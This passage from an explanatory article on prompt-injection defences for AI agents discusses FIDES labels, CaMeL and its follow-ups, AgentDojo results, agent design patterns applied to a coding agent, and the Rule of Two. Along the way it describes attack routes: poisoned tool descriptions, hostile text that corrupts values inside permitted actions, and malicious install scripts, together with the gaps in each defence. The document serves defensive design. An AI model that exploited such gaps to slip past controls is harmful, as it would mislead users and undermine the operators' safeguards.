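2. If the model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
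3. FIDES adds the format to the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text from the same source.

The attacker can still choose the wrong answer, so the developer has to decide whether either one would be safe.

FIDES has some deliberate gaps. Its guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. It also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the poisoned descriptions discussed earlier would enter the model's input with a trusted label. A developer would need another way to check them.

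### How many tasks the agents still complete

A system that refused every action would stop every injection, so tests of these designs also have to measure how much useful work the system completes. On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped all the attacks when its policies were on. With the policies off, practical attacks got through even though FIDES still hid untrusted data.

Costa and colleagues also compared FIDES with a basic agent that had no way to hide data. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With policies off, the mechanism for hiding data reduced the number of completed tasks by a modest 6.3%. Stronger models seem to handle hidden data better.

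CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but they don't claim to have solved prompt injection, and they acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies. AgentDojo's office tasks also suit these designs fairly well, because an assistant can often send a message or move a meeting without the planning model reading anything hostile.

The main evidence for FIDES and CaMeL is that ordinary code enforces the rule whatever the untrusted text contains, whereas the evidence for detectors is mainly their results on fixed benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues didn't test either system, and five of them had also worked on CaMeL, so it would be useful for an independent team to try to break the policies and their implementation.

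### Corrupted data in permitted actions

An attacker may be able to do harm without breaking any policy. In the request about Bob, hostile text could change the document's name without changing his address. If Bob is allowed to read the substitute, CaMeL won't block it, and he receives the wrong file. In the invoice service, a false account number can go into the payment field of a spreadsheet, which is where the plan places account numbers.

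A policy can prevent some of this by requiring that a value come from a more reliable source. For example, the service could take account numbers only from the company's own list of suppliers and reject any invoice with a different number. This doesn't help when no such source exists, as with the amount due if the invoice is the only record of it.

Strict policies also create more exceptions for people to approve. A genuine new supplier won't be on the list, and Bob may have changed his address. Willison worries about designs that require users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades in the field. Too many approval requests would bring back the habituation problem described in the previous section.

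Later work tries to make the method easier to apply. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), on using the system in companies, notes that even restricted Python has features that make a plan hard to analyze in advance. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) continues the work on labels and makes the agent's independence an explicit goal. These are research systems, while Claude Code, Codex and Cursor rely mainly on approvals, reviewers and sandboxes.

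### An agent that has to run what it reads

These designs are hard to apply to coding because the right action often depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would work whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent, but completing everything due today on a to-do list isn't, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar repository is even more open-ended, since each file and error message may change the plan.

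Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published six design patterns for safer agents in June 2025. The patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which is the central trade-off Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The table applies each pattern to an agent that must read a stranger's repository, run its code and fix a bug.

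| Pattern | Restriction | Effect on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | It can start the tests but can't read the errors |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all actions before reading untrusted text | It must plan the repair before seeing the bug |
| Map-reduce | Separate models read each file and return limited answers | It can find likely files, but a limited answer can't hold a repair |
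| Two models | The planning model never sees untrusted text | The quarantined model can write a repair that the planner can't read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles untrusted data, as in CaMeL | The repair has an untrusted label, so a strict policy won't run it |
| Context minimization | The system removes text the model no longer needs | The agent needs the hostile files throughout the task |

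Some of these patterns help with part of the job. A quarantined model could read the setup notes and choose one of three standard ways to install the project, so the attacker couldn't add a command to the agent's plan. But installing the project may run a script that the attacker wrote, as in the Mozilla demonstration, even if every model behaves correctly. CaMeL's labels wouldn't follow data inside that script, because its interpreter tracks only the steps of its own plan.

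Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discussed, is simpler to apply. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- processing untrusted input
- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

The coding agent needs to read the repository, which may contain untrusted text, and to edit and run code. Under the rule, it can't also have access to sensitive data, so it has to work in a sandbox that holds no passwords, customer data or private projects. If the repository itself is confidential and contains text from strangers, the agent has all three abilities, and the rule requires supervision.

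The rule is a quick way to spot dangerous combinations, but two abilities can still be enough for an attack. For example, an agent with no access to private data could still send malicious traffic to other computers. A developer also has to count everything the agent can reach, including credentials held by its tools.

For a coding agent, the practical approach is to let untrusted text influence work inside the sandbox, where the agent can change its plan as often as it needs to, and to treat the finished repair as untrusted. With the human review and separate publishing credentials described earlier, an injection can still cause a bad repair, but it can't release that repair to customers by itself.
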